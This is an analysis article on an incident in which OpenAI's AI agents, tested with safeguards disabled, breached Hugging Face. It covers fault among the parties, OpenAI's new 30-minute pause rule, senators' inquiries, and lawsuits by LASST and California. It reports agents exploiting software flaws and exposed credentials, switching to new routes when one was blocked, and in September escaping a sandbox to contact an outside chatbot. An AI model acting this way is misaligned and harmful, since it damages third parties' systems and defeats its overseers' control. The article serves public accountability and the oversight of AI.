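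This is a good argument for accepting the invitation. The public knows far more about the attack than it would have learned from OpenAI alone, and the report includes findings that embarrass the company. But the argument also shows how much the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

Anyone who wants AI incidents investigated like air accidents could reasonably ask for more. After a plane crash, a government body usually decides what to investigate and has a legal right to the flight recorders. It can also ask whether the airline ignored earlier warnings, and the airline cannot remove passages from the final report. An inquiry with those powers could have interviewed the staff who were on call on 27 June. Air-accident investigators aim to prevent the next crash and generally leave blame to the courts, so the inquiry might not have blamed the staff, but it would have given the courts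 a better account of the decision.

OpenAI has since offered outside researchers wider access, but it still sets the limits. Inc. Russia reports that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are taking part in a pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November. Their researchers will be able to examine experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, including some of what the summer's inquiry left out. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

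### Other parties that contributed

The agents exploited weaknesses belonging to several companies and individuals. The last column gives a tentative view of how much each seems to be at fault.

| Party | Contribution | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the test with safeguards off, trained the main model to be persistent and collaborative, and resumed testing after earlier break-ins | The most, because it controlled the test and had seen warnings |
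| ExploitGym's developers | Included tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way | Little: this was unintentional, and they estimate that 30–40% of the targets may be affected |
| JFrog, which makes the package store | Its software had several previously unknown flaws | Unclear: it depends on whether reasonable testing would have found them |
| Hugging Face | Two flaws in its dataset processor let the agents in | Possibly some, though it was also the main victim |
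| Users of Hugging Face and another service | Left working credentials exposed online | Some carelessness, but they could hardly have expected this |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Ran an application that needed no login, which agents used as a base | Some carelessness; Modal's own platform was not breached |

Any of these may have been necessary for the attack, but it is hard to be sure because the agents were good at finding another route when one closed. For instance, OpenAI reported a flaw in the package store to JFrog on 6 July, and the agents had found a different flaw by 8 July.

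The logs can show how the agents used each weakness, but not whether JFrog had a duty to discover its flaws earlier or how carefully Hugging Face should have checked its software. OpenAI's duties are easier to identify. It switched off safeguards for a legitimate reason, to measure the models' full abilities, but doing so gave it more reason to watch the test closely.

### What had followed by December 2026

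OpenAI itself made the quickest changes. It stopped running ExploitGym, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. It also tightened network restrictions, expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and set up a round-the-clock response system. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

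OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly by making pausing the default when people are unsure.

The rule may not have worked well at first. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

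Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. He called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties sent separate requests for information. These questions come closer to the June decision than METR's terms allowed, but a senator's letter does not itself impose a penalty.

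The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and of failing to supervise the agents carefully after disabling their safeguards.

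LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to require safer development practices. It may have difficulty showing that it was harmed. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and LASST claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

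California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a potentially more serious case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and claims OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court had tested the claims by mid-November. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

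The gap between 80 and 27 illustrates what a forum with legal powers can add. METR could study one incident in depth because OpenAI invited it to, but the terms did not let METR ask whether similar incidents had occurred. If California's figures are right, the state's investigators obtained a count the public did not have.

Neither lawsuit depends much on which agent did what. OpenAI launched all the agents, and California's AB 316 should prevent it from arguing in its defence that they acted autonomously. The May and June warnings will probably be more useful to the state than the 70,000 messages from July in showing that the attack was foreseeable. The best evidence may be emails, shift notes and testimony from the people who saw the first message board.

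The detailed records could matter more when a court calculates penalties. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered, which seems unlikely, each entity would owe $44 million. The state has also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance. If that order forced the company to change how it tests its models, complying could cost far more than either sum.
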